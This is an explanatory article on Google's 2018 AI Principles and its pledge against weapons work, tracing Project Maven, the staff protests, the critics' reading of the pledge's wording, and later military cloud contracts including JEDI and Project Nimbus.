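# Google's 2018 AI Principles and its pledge not to build AI for weapons

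## Project Maven and the staff protests, 2017 to June 2018

Google's AI Principles are the company's public statement of how it will develop and use artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, published the first version on 7 June 2018, which listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons. Google rewrote the principles on 4 February 2025 and dropped that list. The 2018 version came out of an internal dispute over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme to analyse drone video with machine learning. Thousands of employees objected to Google's part in it, about a dozen resigned, and on 1 June 2018 management told staff that it would not renew the contract.

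Google had reportedly accepted a similar limit in 2014, when it bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind. DeepMind's founders are said to have agreed to the sale on the condition that Google would not use their technology for military purposes.

### What Project Maven was

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven on 26 April 2017 because drones were sending back more video than people could watch. His founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), directed the new team to start by automating some of the viewing and sorting of drone footage in the campaign against the Islamic State group (ISIS). If the early rounds went well, similar technology was to spread to other areas of defense intelligence.

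Project Maven used ordinary computer vision. People marked objects such as cars, buildings and people in existing footage, and developers trained algorithms on the marked images to pick out similar objects in new video for an analyst to check. Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine who ran the project, said in a talk in the summer of 2017 that it would start with 38 classes of object, and that he hoped one analyst would eventually get through two or three times as much work. Either side of the later argument at Google could have quoted the talk. *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, the Department of Defense's official account, reports Cukor's statement that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but also his statement that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

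The Intercept (2018) later reported that Google won its contract in September 2017. Google worked through ECS Federal, a technology company in Virginia, rather than supplying the Pentagon directly. What Google supplied became a point of dispute. Conger and Cameron broke the story in *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, for the technology site Gizmodo. A Google spokesperson told them that the company was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, to help recognise objects in unclassified data. By that description, Google was supplying a general-purpose tool available to anyone, which the Pentagon could have kept using without the contract.

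An internal Google timeline, obtained for The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018), suggests that Google was building a custom product for the military. In October 2017, a Google Cloud team travelled to Beale Air Force Base, a hub for drone pilots, to meet the Air Force analysts who would use the product and start testing it in June 2018. The general in charge of Maven, Jack Shanahan, had visited a Google laboratory the week before and met 50 members of the project team. Google's engineers kept adjusting the product with the military, including its user interface, and were considering "more challenging use-cases" beyond detecting and classifying objects. Quartz reported, based on emails Gizmodo had seen, that Google had pitched a surveillance tool in the style of Google Earth. It would let users click on a building to see everything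 associated with it, and follow vehicles and crowds across a whole city in near-real time. The pitch doesn't show that Google delivered such a tool, but it suggests that the military wanted more than free software to download.

### How the staff found out

A few people inside Google objected from the start. One of the campaign's organisers, using the pseudonym Kim, told Ben Tarnoff in an interview that the first dissent came in September 2017. Kim's account is partisan, but it is the most detailed there is of the early months. By January 2018 at least a dozen teams knew of the contract. A group from several parts of the company, including the cloud business and DeepMind, took their concerns to Diane Greene, the chief executive of Google Cloud, and to the ethics compliance and human resources staff, who by Kim's account dismissed them. So in late February the group described the project on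 Google's internal social network. Gizmodo published the story about a week later, on 6 March, and The Intercept's *Google Is Quietly Providing AI Technology for Drone Strike Targeting Project* (2018) followed the same day.

The people behind the internal post then helped write an open letter to Pichai, which Sarkar and Kotler's *Google to McKinsey* reprints in full. It opens, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signatories demanded that Google cancel Maven at once and draft, publicise and enforce a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". Much of their argument concerned reputation. They thought that Maven would associate Google with arms contractors such as Raytheon, damage the public's trust in it and make it harder to hire. They did not accept that Microsoft's and Amazon's involvement excused Google's, and they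 wrote that a company cannot outsource moral responsibility for its technology to third parties.

Kim recalled a hundred signatures on the first night and a thousand within a day. At an all-hands meeting, a former Defense Department employee asked what voice staff had in the matter besides the question session. Google co-founder Sergey Brin replied, in effect, that their voice was being able to ask, and that few companies would allow even that. Kim conceded that this was true, but thought Brin's reply led several hundred more people to sign.

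The count kept rising, which is why reports differ. Shane and Wakabayashi (2018), in *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project*, gave more than 3,100 signatures in early April, dozens of senior engineers' among them. Gizmodo (2018) gave nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Firstpost more than 4,600 in June. (In 2026, when a new Pentagon deal prompted another staff letter, Fortune (2026) put the signatures at close to 600.)

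Management responded with more meetings, including three two-hour sessions, for the American, European and Asian offices, that any employee could join. Executives told staff that they were drawing up ethical principles for military work but could not pause the business while they did so. In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. They had reasons besides the drone work. Several said that executives had become less open about controversial decisions and less willing to listen, and one had concluded that they could no longer recommend Google as a place to work. Firstpost later counted at least 13 departures. Some accounts refer to "dozens", but the specific figures reported are close to twelve.

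Outside support came first from the Tech Workers Coalition, a labour group that started a petition in April asking Google to drop Maven and the rest of the technology industry to refuse Pentagon work. In May three academics, Peter Asaro, Lilly Irani and Lucy Suchman, followed with an open letter, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control published. It had more than 90 signatures on its first day and 1,179 by 25 June, including those of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and of Terry Winograd, who had supervised the doctoral work of Google's co-founder Larry Page. Kim thought the letter put particular pressure on Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, who was also a Stanford professor.

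### Whether it was weapons work

Google said in its defence that the software "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Greene assured staff that it would not fly drones or launch weapons. A spokesperson added in April that the technology was meant to save lives and spare people tedious work. Google's description of the software seems to have been accurate. Sources familiar with the programme told the Center for Public Integrity that the algorithms tagged types of object in video and did not select targets or order strikes.

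The letter's signatories did not really dispute that. They replied that Greene had ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that once the military had the technology, it could easily use it for others. The Intercept noted in its first report that, according to the Pentagon's own announcement, intelligence analysts had already used Maven's output for drone strikes against ISIS. The two sides largely agreed on what the program did with an image. Their disagreement, which no further facts about the code could have settled, was over whether a supplier is responsible for what its own component does or for the purpose of the whole system.

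The academics argued the second view most strongly. Their letter tied Maven to targeted killing, and especially to "signature strikes", in which the military attacks people because their behaviour, seen from the air, fits a pattern, rather than because of anything it knows they have done. They argued that better image recognition would not fix this, because the problem lies in inferring guilt from a pattern and in the lack of accountability for doing so. They also predicted that commanders would be tempted to reduce or drop human review as they came to trust the software.

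The evidence on that prediction is mixed, and most of it came later. In 2018 human review still mattered because the software was poor. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, recounts that the first special operators to receive the software, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. Even after a contractor helped them get some use out of it, more than half of its detections were wrong. An early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, by contrast, credited the programme with "frankly incredible success". Years after Google had left, when the project had better models and a new platform from the data company Palantir, one officer described approving the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." A general who had championed the system agreed that it was a weapons system.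 This is roughly the drift the academics had feared, though a person was still approving the conclusions.

The claim about saving lives is also unsettled. A member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for the deaths of ten Afghan civilians in a US drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul, saying without proof that it had delayed better image analysis. One Google engineer who had opposed the contract complained that people who talk of saving lives "don't really specify how". Kraus thinks her complaint is easy to answer, since software can spot civilians whom a tired analyst misses. But he grants that faster targeting may also lead commanders to order more strikes, and that the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

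Many employees were concerned about more than the software. Kim stressed that Google's workforce was international and that many supporters of the campaign came from places where the American military had done great damage. A New York Times opinion piece in May argued that Maven served US national security, but it had little effect inside the company, even on people who did not want the contract cancelled.

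### The leaked emails and the end of the contract

Management's position depended on trust, which was already weakened and fell much further when The Intercept published leaked emails on 31 May. Greene had told a company meeting that the contract was "only" for $9 million. In the emails, written in September 2017, Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team described a total deal of $25 million to $30 million, of which Google would receive $15 million over 18 months. She wrote that spending was expected to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. Greene may have been referring to a single year, since $15 million over 18 months is $10 million a year, but that would not account for the $250 million. Black also called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to cloud computing, apparently a reference to JEDI, a ten-year cloud contract worth $10 billion that Google hoped to win.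 She described the Pentagon's fast-tracking of Google's security certification as "priceless".

The emails also showed executives working out how to present the deal. Li suggested publicizing it as "vanilla cloud technology" (storage, networks, security) and told colleagues to "avoid at ALL COSTS any mention or implication of AI" (SiliconANGLE, 2018). She feared a story that Google was secretly building AI weapons. Black expected the contract to become public eventually and asked whether it would be better to release the news on Google's own terms. Google never announced it, and its agreement with ECS Federal barred press releases without mutual consent.

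Kim concluded that the leadership had lied about everything: the money, the "non-offensive" purpose, and the claim that Google was building nothing custom. The documents support the accusation on the money and the custom work, but they add little on the purpose, since none of them describes Google's software choosing whom to strike.

On 1 June 2018, at Google Cloud's weekly "weather report" staff meeting, Greene announced that Google would not seek another Maven contract. According to TOLOnews, citing Gizmodo, she said that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the contract when it was seeking military work more aggressively.

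This was less than the letter had asked for, since Google meant to finish the contract. The Intercept's sources said the contract would expire in March 2019, which fits an 18-month term starting in September 2017, though *Reports* (2018) put the expiry at the end of 2019. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, had again told staff there would be no renewal. Walker added that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's basic cloud computing service. According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, with a different company maintaining them, until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work.

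Google had not yet met the staff's second demand, for a policy. Greene told the meeting that new ethical principles on the use of AI would follow the next week, and a Google Cloud spokesperson had already confirmed that they would rule out its use in weaponry. The company did not promise to refuse other military contracts involving AI, and it was still competing for JEDI. The staff had asked for a ban on "warfare technology", which plainly covers software that labels drone video for a military campaign. They and Google had spent three months disputing whether such software counts as "weaponry".

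## What the June 2018 text promised and how it was received

Six days after Greene's announcement, on 7 June 2018, Google published the promised policy as a blog post by Pichai, *AI at Google: our principles*. According to an internal email seen by Paresh Dave of Reuters, a committee of nine employees had drafted it. Pichai called its principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". The policy listed seven objectives against which Google would assess its uses of AI and four kinds of application it would not pursue.

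### The objectives

The first six objectives are general. Google's AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, undergo safety testing, stay accountable to people, protect privacy by design and meet high scientific standards. The seventh, that Google should make AI available for uses that fit the principles, matters more for military work, because it deals with technology that can do both good and harm. Google promised to "work to limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" and named four factors it would consider:

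- the primary purpose and likely use of the technology, including how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use
- its nature and uniqueness, meaning whether Google is offering something unique or something more generally available
- scale, meaning whether its use will have a significant impact
- the nature of Google's involvement, which may be supplying a general-purpose tool, integrating tools for a customer or building a custom product

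Google and its staff had already fought over the last of these factors, the nature of Google's involvement, during the Maven dispute. Presumably Google bears more responsibility for what it builds to order than for what anyone can download, but the post doesn't state this or assign weights to the factors.

A promise to "work to limit" abuse is also fairly weak. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) cites CNBC's observation that Google's earlier guidelines were more explicit. Google reportedly said it changed the wording because it can't control every use of its technology.

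### The exclusions

Google promised not to "design or deploy AI" in four areas. The first is technology likely to cause "overall harm". This is more a balancing test than a ban, because where there is a material risk of harm, Google can go ahead, but only if it judges for itself that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

The weapons pledge covers "weapons or other technologies" whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to "directly facilitate" their injury. It makes no exception for a weapon that would save more lives than it took.

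The grammar is ambiguous, though. The words about injury may restrict only the "other technologies", which would mean Google ruled out all weapons, or they may restrict the weapons too. Miles Brundage, then an AI policy researcher at Oxford, seems to have read it the second way. In Bloomberg's *Google Renounces AI Weapons; Will Still Work With Military*, he pointed out that the focus on "injury to people" could still allow cyberattacks and autonomous weapons aimed at buildings. The first reading fits better with the rest of what Google published that day. Pichai wrote further down that "we are not developing AI for use in weapons", and Greene, in a companion post for Google Cloud customers, ruled out AI for "weaponized systems". Neither limited this to weapons that injure people.

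The word "principal" allows technology with a secondary harmful use, such as translation software that soldiers sometimes take on a raid. "Implementation" presumably refers to how people use the technology, so the ban would cover a system that mainly served to injure people in practice, even if it was designed for a harmless purpose. "Directly facilitate" extends the ban beyond the weapon to whatever helps someone use it, but "directly" keeps the ban from covering everything an army buys. Google did not say how many steps may lie between a product and an injury before the help stops being direct.

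Google's surveillance pledge ruled out technology that gathers or uses information for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms", but did not name any norms. Peter Asaro, who helped organise the academics' letter against Maven, told Bloomberg that the norms on espionage, mass surveillance and even drone surveillance are all contested. The pledge forbids very little if a norm is whatever states commonly do, but a good deal if it is what human rights law requires. Both Dave and *Google Sets Limits on Its Use of AI but Allows Defense Work*, a Wired report republished by Portside, quote the pledge as ending with the words "of human rights". The published post lacks those words, which would have pointed to the stricter meaning. The reporters may have had an earlier draft, since the Wired report also quotes Pichai as feeling a "special responsibility" where the post says "deep".

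The fourth exclusion is technology "whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The test is purpose alone, so the exclusion does not cover a product with a lawful purpose but unlawful effects.

Pichai then listed military and government work that Google would continue, including cybersecurity, training, military recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. He added that Google would "actively look for more ways" to help. The staff had written that Google should not be in the business of war, which arguably includes recruiting and training soldiers.

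Google did not present the exclusions as permanent. Pichai wrote in his post that the company was willing to adapt, and Google's *AI Principles*, an undated PDF of the same objectives and exclusions, ends with the warning that "this list may evolve".

### Four test cases

The weapons pledge clearly bars software that selects people for an army to attack, whatever its benefits, because the software's principal purpose is to help injure people. Having a person approve each strike wouldn't change this, since the pledge covers technology that causes or facilitates injury. The pledge is less clear about software that selects only empty buildings or incoming missiles. Google could build such software under Brundage's reading of the pledge, but not if the company meant to stay out of weapons altogether.

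Image analysis for search and rescue is permitted, since Pichai said Google would continue search and rescue work. But a program that finds a lost hiker in aerial video is technically similar to one that finds a fighter. Google's first factor would require the company to consider how adaptable the program is to harmful uses, but it sets no limit on adaptability. If a customer later used the program mainly to find people to attack, the word "implementation" would seem to bring it under the weapons pledge, though Google would first have to learn of that use.

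Ordinary cloud storage for an army falls outside the exclusions because storage isn't AI. It is also a general-purpose tool that other companies sell. Greene confirmed that "other forms of cloud initiatives" with the government would continue. But an army could run its own targeting software on Google's machines, and it is unclear whether Google would then be "deploying" that software. Greene conceded that Google could not control all downstream uses. GeekWire wrote that the new rules might rule Google out of the JEDI cloud contract if the Pentagon insisted on a single supplier for a system that would also serve troops in battle. The exclusions did not prevent Google from supplying plain storage and computing, though including an AI service in the same package would have raised the question of whether they applied.

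Maven, custom software that labeled objects in drone video, is the hard case. The factors count against it because Google was adapting the product for one military customer and the Pentagon had said that analysts used Maven's output for strikes. It is less clear whether Maven "directly" facilitated injury. Robert Work, who had founded Maven, called the employees' reasoning "a bank shot", according to C4ISRNET's *Why Google's Project Maven pullout is a moral hazard* (2018), because people would review the data before anyone used it in a strike. That argument is not decisive, since targeting software would still fall under the pledge even if people reviewed its output. But Maven's software marked cars and buildings as well as people, and analysts had many uses for the results, so one could reasonably say that its principal purpose was to process the video. Greene came close to this when she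 wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". In Defense One's *Google Wants More Work from the Defense Department* (2019), Jack Shanahan, the general who had run the project, still insisted that Maven "was not a weapons project".

The wording alone would not have settled whether Google could take the Maven contract. Google nonetheless said it would not have bid had the principles existed, Bloomberg reported, and an unnamed official told Dave that the work was too close to weaponry even though its focus was non-offensive. A spokesperson quoted in the Portside version of the Wired report said more cautiously that Google "likely" wouldn't take part again, because Maven did not follow the "spirit" of the guidelines. This appeal to the spirit suggests that the wording was not enough to rule the work out. Greene also promised to complete the existing contract in a way "consistent with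 our AI principles", which would have been impossible if the principles flatly prohibited the work. Google's executives had judged that Maven conflicted with the principles, but the text left them free to judge a similar contract differently. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, likewise found it unclear whether the principles would keep Google out of another such programme.

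### Employees, rights groups and the press

Employees told Bloomberg that the internal reception was lukewarm. One signatory of the letter thought the principles didn't go far enough but was glad that Google had finally addressed the issue. Before Google published the principles, another employee had said that any rules would be hard to trust if only the company interpreted and enforced them, because business interests could skew its decisions.

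The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had opposed Google's Maven contract, called the announcement "a big win for ethical AI principles" on Twitter (Charpentrat and Lever, 2018, *Google rules out using artificial intelligence for weapons*). In a longer analysis the same day, EFF called the principles a good first step but regretted that Google had not committed to independent review, since the public would have to rely on secret internal processes. EFF also wanted Google to tie its surveillance pledge to the Necessary and Proportionate Principles, a set of standards for state surveillance written by civil society groups, because countries commonly spy on one another's citizens. It thought it would be better still for Google to try to avoid building AI surveillance systems at all.

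Google planned to enforce the principles through an internal review board. On the day Google published them, Faisal bin Ali Jaber, whose brother-in-law had died in a US drone strike in Yemen, wrote to Sergey Brin and offered to serve as an external ethics adviser on defence work.

Two other critiques concentrated on human rights law. In *Google: New Guiding Principles on AI*, the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19 welcomed the effort but complained that Google had not defined "AI" or "harm", or explained how it would weigh a harm to one group against a benefit to another. Its best point was that companies often collect data for some other purpose, and the police or intelligence agencies then compel them to hand it over. A pledge about technology built for surveillance does little to prevent that. ARTICLE 19 also objected that Google had no solution for technology with both civilian and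 harmful uses. This is a little unfair, since the four factors address that problem, though they don't resolve it.

Lorna McGregor and Vivian Ng (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Google's new principles on AI need to be better at protecting human rights*, written for The Conversation. They argued that balancing risks against benefits is incompatible with human rights, because a company may not benefit some people at the expense of the rights of others. They wanted impact assessments, independent oversight and a way for people to bring a claim if Google had harmed their rights. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar observation in a tweet, saying that the principles owed more to Bentham than to Kant but were "a good start".

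McGregor and Ng's objection to weighing gains against losses applies to Google's first objective and first exclusion, but not to the weapons pledge, which involves no such weighing. They also somewhat overstate the law, which lets states limit some rights, including privacy, when the limit is necessary and proportionate. But they were right that international standards for business cover the effects of a company's actions as well as their purpose, while Google's fourth exclusion mentions only purpose.

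Many journalists found the text too vague. The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) called it useless and would have preferred Google to refuse to build AI for any organisation without its own clear ethical guidelines. It mostly criticised the objectives and barely discussed the exclusions, where Google was more specific. Bloomberg's *What Google's AI Principles Left Out* distinguished between the two and found Google explicit about weapons but evasive about nearly everything else. It asked which surveillance norms Google had in mind, given that China watches its own citizens and that Barack Obama had allegedly approved tapping Angela Merkel's phone.

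Supporters thought some looseness was unavoidable. The technology commentator Lauren Weinstein had criticized Google's part in Maven, but praised the new text in *Google's New AI Principles Are a Model for the World* as balanced and "above all" realistic. Weinstein saw a real difference between using AI to kill more efficiently and using it defensively, and thought Google was right to continue military work that was unlikely to cause overall harm. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking a ban on fully autonomous weapons, also welcomed the pledge, according to Castelino, and pressed Google to endorse a treaty. Google had gone further than it needed to compared with its competitors. Microsoft's chief executive, for example, had proposed AI principles in 2016 without mentioning the military.

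### The objections from the defence side

US officials and their allies mostly objected to Google's withdrawal from Maven and the attitude behind it, rather than the wording of the principles. Representative Pete King, a New York Republican, called the withdrawal "a defeat for U.S. national security". Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, agreed in an opinion piece in Newsday. He argued that Maven's software was meant in large part to help the military avoid hitting civilians, and that employees who feared autonomous killing should have stayed on the project to influence it. Klon Kitchen, in the Heritage Foundation's *Google Searching for Moral High Ground in the Wrong Places* (2018), called Google's employees gifted but "profoundly ignorant" and argued that the government cannot protect the country without direct support from technology companies.

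Work made the fullest case against Google's withdrawal from Maven at a conference on 26 June 2018. Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018) reports his explanation that the Pentagon had picked video analysis for Maven because it seemed the "least objectionable" task available. Three teams of seven people, working constantly, could get through only about 15 per cent of the footage. Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018) reports that he granted the results might end in "us taking a shot", but said they might also save 500 Americans, allies or innocent civilians. He argued that Google's employees had therefore created "an enormous moral hazard to themselves".

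At the same event, Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, replied that counting lives saved obscures a technology's second- and third-order effects, and that a multinational's help to the American defence industry might reach other countries. Christina Monaco of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency wondered how anyone would count the lives saved by not acting. Work's figure of 500 was hypothetical, but his argument is still a serious objection to the weapons pledge, because the pledge does not allow for weighing lives.

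Work also objected to Google's AI centre in Beijing. He said the Chinese military would use anything the centre produced, under China's policy of "civil-military fusion". This became the main charge against Google in 2019. At a Senate hearing on 14 March, the acting defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan (not General Shanahan), complained of Google's "lack of support for the Department of Defense" (Doubleday, 2019, *Acting SECDEF rebukes Google's 'lack of support' for DOD*). General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said that Google's work in China indirectly benefited the Chinese military, then corrected himself: "It's more of a direct benefit." Two days later, President Trump tweeted that Google was helping China's military "but not the U.S."

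Google replied that it was not working with the Chinese military and was working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity, recruiting and healthcare, according to a statement quoted in Fox News' *Top US defense officials slam Google for its work with China*. Pichai also met Trump and Dunford, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military*. That summer the investor Peter Thiel went further and called Google's conduct "treasonous". Gizmodo's *New York Times Publishes Anti-Google Rant* noted that he hadn't substantiated his suggestion that Chinese spies had infiltrated the company, and that he sat on the board of Facebook, a competitor.

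The charge that Google refused to help its own military was too broad. When Senator Josh Hawley suggested that Google was refusing, even Patrick Shanahan answered that he hadn't heard the word "refuse", according to the transcript Hawley's office published as *In Exchange with Hawley* (2019). In that exchange, neither he nor Dunford named any technology that had passed from Google to the Chinese army. The weapons pledge also applied to all customers, including Chinese ones. But it covered only what Google itself designed or deployed, so it didn't address Work's fear that the Chinese military would adopt civilian research for its own use.

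Google's tone had changed by November 2019, when Kent Walker appeared on stage at a conference with General Shanahan and described the withdrawal from Maven as a one-time "reset" while Google worked out its principles and review processes. "We're eager to do more," he said, according to Breaking Defense (2019). Roll Call's *Google looks past Project Maven to work anew with the Pentagon* (2019) reported that Google was now ready to do many kinds of defence work that did not involve weapons, and that Walker attributed this position to the 2018 principles.

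## How Google applied the principles to its contracts, 2018 to 2024

The review process that Walker credited in 2019 ran almost entirely inside Google, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from the company's own yearly reports.

### The internal review

Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update*, published in 2019, describes how the company reviewed projects. Product teams considered the issues first, with help from privacy, legal and abuse specialists. A "responsible innovation team" handled the day-to-day assessments and kept a record of precedents. It included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers, some of them part-time. On some cases Google also consulted senior experts from across Alphabet, its parent company, who could decide whether a product launched. Senior executives handled the most difficult cases and those that would set policy for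 several products. Google wrote that it had reviewed "hundreds" of projects in the first year.

Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes a more formal review process. Any employee could request a review, and the central team also looked for risky projects among planned research and customer deals. A council of senior executives could order changes to a project or stop it. Google Cloud, which handles most of the company's government business, had its own committee to vet custom deals and another for AI products in development. Google also required Cloud employees who dealt with customers to take training in the principles.

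One published case concerns a research paper on text-to-speech software. The researchers had found a way to train a system once on a large amount of speech and then adapt it to a new voice with much less data. This could help people who had lost their voices to illness or surgery, but it could also help someone impersonate another person or get past a voice-activated lock. The reviewers asked whether publishing the paper might cause overall harm, which the first of the four exclusions covers, and whether the system might work unfairly for some ages and accents. They concluded that the potential for misuse was limited because the system needed better recordings than an impersonator could collect from the internet, and listeners could still tell its output from the real speaker. Google published the paper but withheld the models and the code for building them from arbitrary recordings. After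 several similar cases reached the executive council, it decided that Google would not open-source any text-to-speech models.

So the reviewers could do more than approve or reject a project, and they sometimes gave up something useful to reduce a risk. But Google chose which cases to publish, and none of the six in the two reports involved a military customer, so they don't show how Google interpreted "directly facilitate" when a defence ministry wanted to buy something.

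The nearest Google came to that subject was facial recognition. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company affirmed in 2018 that it would not release a general-purpose facial recognition service for developers, although customers in several industries had asked for one. Google instead built a tool that recognised celebrities in professionally produced video, and hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a human rights consultancy, to assess it. BSR warned that customers might repurpose the tool for surveillance. Google then limited it to vetted media companies, defined "celebrity" narrowly and prevented customers from adding other faces. These restrictions were stricter than the surveillance pledge required, since many of the customers Google turned away presumably had lawful uses in mind.

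BSR could advise Google, but it had no standing role in the reviews. On 26 March 2019, in response to demands for outside oversight, Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise it on difficult questions under the 2018 principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Some critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Another appointee, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, declined to serve. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, and the internal reviews continued without a permanent outside body.

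### From JEDI to the 2022 Pentagon contract

Google made its first big decision about a military contract under the principles on 8 October 2018, when it announced that it would not compete for JEDI. Bids were due four days later. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted a spokesman as saying that "we couldn't be assured that it would align with our AI Principles" and that parts of the contract required government certifications Google didn't have.

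Google's lack of security certifications was probably enough to rule it out of the JEDI contract. The contract required Level 6, a Pentagon security authorisation that apparently only Amazon held, according to Federal News Network (2018). Microsoft had reached Level 5. Google had only a provisional certification for data needing "moderate" security, according to a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360. Alfred Rivera, a former Pentagon technology official, suggested that Google's reluctance to build separate infrastructure for the department, or to let it inspect Google's code and systems, was also an obstacle. JEDI is therefore weak evidence that the principles lost Google a contract it could otherwise have won.

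Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why Google had waited until four days before the deadline to pass on JEDI, the contract in question. She also reported that some people wondered why the principles ruled out JEDI while Google went on developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

Google's ethical reason was still plausible. Aileen Black, the Google sales executive whose emails had leaked during the Maven dispute, linked it to the Pentagon's plan to choose a single supplier, though she denied that the decision had anything to do with Maven. A sole supplier could hardly choose among the department's uses of the system. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Dana Deasy, had said that the system would "revolutionize how we fight and win wars", and The Spokesman-Review's *Google bows out of Pentagon's $10 billion cloud-computing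 race* noted that the winner might have little control over what the military did with it. Google said that it would have bid for portions of the work if the Pentagon had allowed several suppliers. It could then have left any conflicting work to a competitor, which would have kept it within its pledge but made little difference to what the Pentagon could buy.

Google soon began to remove the practical obstacle. In November 2019, Walker said the company was "pursuing actively additional certifications" to host classified data, Defense One reported. Meanwhile, the Pentagon awarded the JEDI contract to Microsoft, and Amazon challenged the award. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021 and planned to replace it with the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, which would have several suppliers.

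Almost 1,000 Google employees voted for a question at an all-staff meeting in November 2021 about why the company was pursuing the new contract after turning down JEDI. According to NBC DFW's *Google's Pursuit of Military Cloud Deal Was Among Top Issues*, Thomas Kurian, who had succeeded Greene as head of Google Cloud, answered that there would be many areas where Google could help "with no conflict to Google's AI principles", and that no single supplier would have to do all the work. His answer was consistent with what Google had said about JEDI, but it depended on Google turning down unsuitable work later, and employees would have had no obvious way to check whether it did.

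In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded the contract to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022), in *Pentagon splits $9 billion cloud computer network contract between 4 firms*, expected it to become a backbone for modern war operations. The Department of Defense announced that the contract would provide cloud services "at all classification levels, from headquarters to the tactical edge", meaning devices that troops use in the field. The $9 billion was a ceiling. According to AFCEA's *Google Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Contract*, the Pentagon committed no money when it made the award and would pay for individual orders as it placed them. Whether Google kept its weapons pledge would depend on what those orders contained. The award itself did not break it, since Google had said from the start that it would keep working with the military.

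### Project Nimbus

By then Google had signed a contract that left it far less room to refuse work. In 2021 Google and Amazon agreed to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government and military under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* draws on documents prepared for Google's executives. Google provided computing power, data storage and analysis, videoconferencing, and AI tools that included software for detecting objects in images and video. These tools were mostly general-purpose, but Google expected the Ministry of Defense to be the largest customer under the contract, spending $525 million between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government.

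How the ministry used the tools is harder to establish. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, writes that training materials leaked in 2022 showed that the ministry had access to face detection, object tracking and "sentiment analysis". Face detection finds a face without identifying the person, so it is not the service Google had declined to sell. Breese also writes that the ministry used the Nimbus tools to identify and track Palestinians. However, one of the two reports she cites for this, a New York Times story from March 2024, concerned Google Photos, a consumer product available without a government contract.

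Before Google signed the Nimbus contract, its lawyers, policy staff and consultants wrote that the services could be "linked to" human rights violations, including Israeli activity in the West Bank. BSR, the consultancy that had assessed the celebrity tool, recommended withholding AI from the Israeli military and other sensitive customers, as Google had done in some other countries. It also recommended that Google check how customers used the services and write the AI Principles into the contract, which would have committed Israel not to use Nimbus for weapons or surveillance. The 2018 principles bound only Google, so without such a clause, a customer who built a weapon with Google's tools would not be breaking any promise to Google about AI.

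Israel did not add the principles to the contract, and Google did not withhold its AI tools from the military. Google had little bargaining power. The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* quotes a December 2020 email in which a Google lawyer, Edward du Boulay, warned executives that a winning bid would mean accepting "a non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". The Israeli government could also change the contract without Google's consent.

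Google's standard defence was that Israeli ministries had agreed to its terms of service and acceptable use policy. Google's public terms prohibit uses that can cause death or serious injury. But the Israeli government wrote in an overview of Nimbus on its contracting website that it had "adjusted" the suppliers' service agreements, and that the adjusted terms "are the only terms that shall apply". The finance ministry told The Intercept that these terms were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the prohibition on causing injury still applies. Google's spokesperson declined to discuss the adjusted terms, saying only that the company had been "very clear" about what governed the contract and that "nothing has changed".

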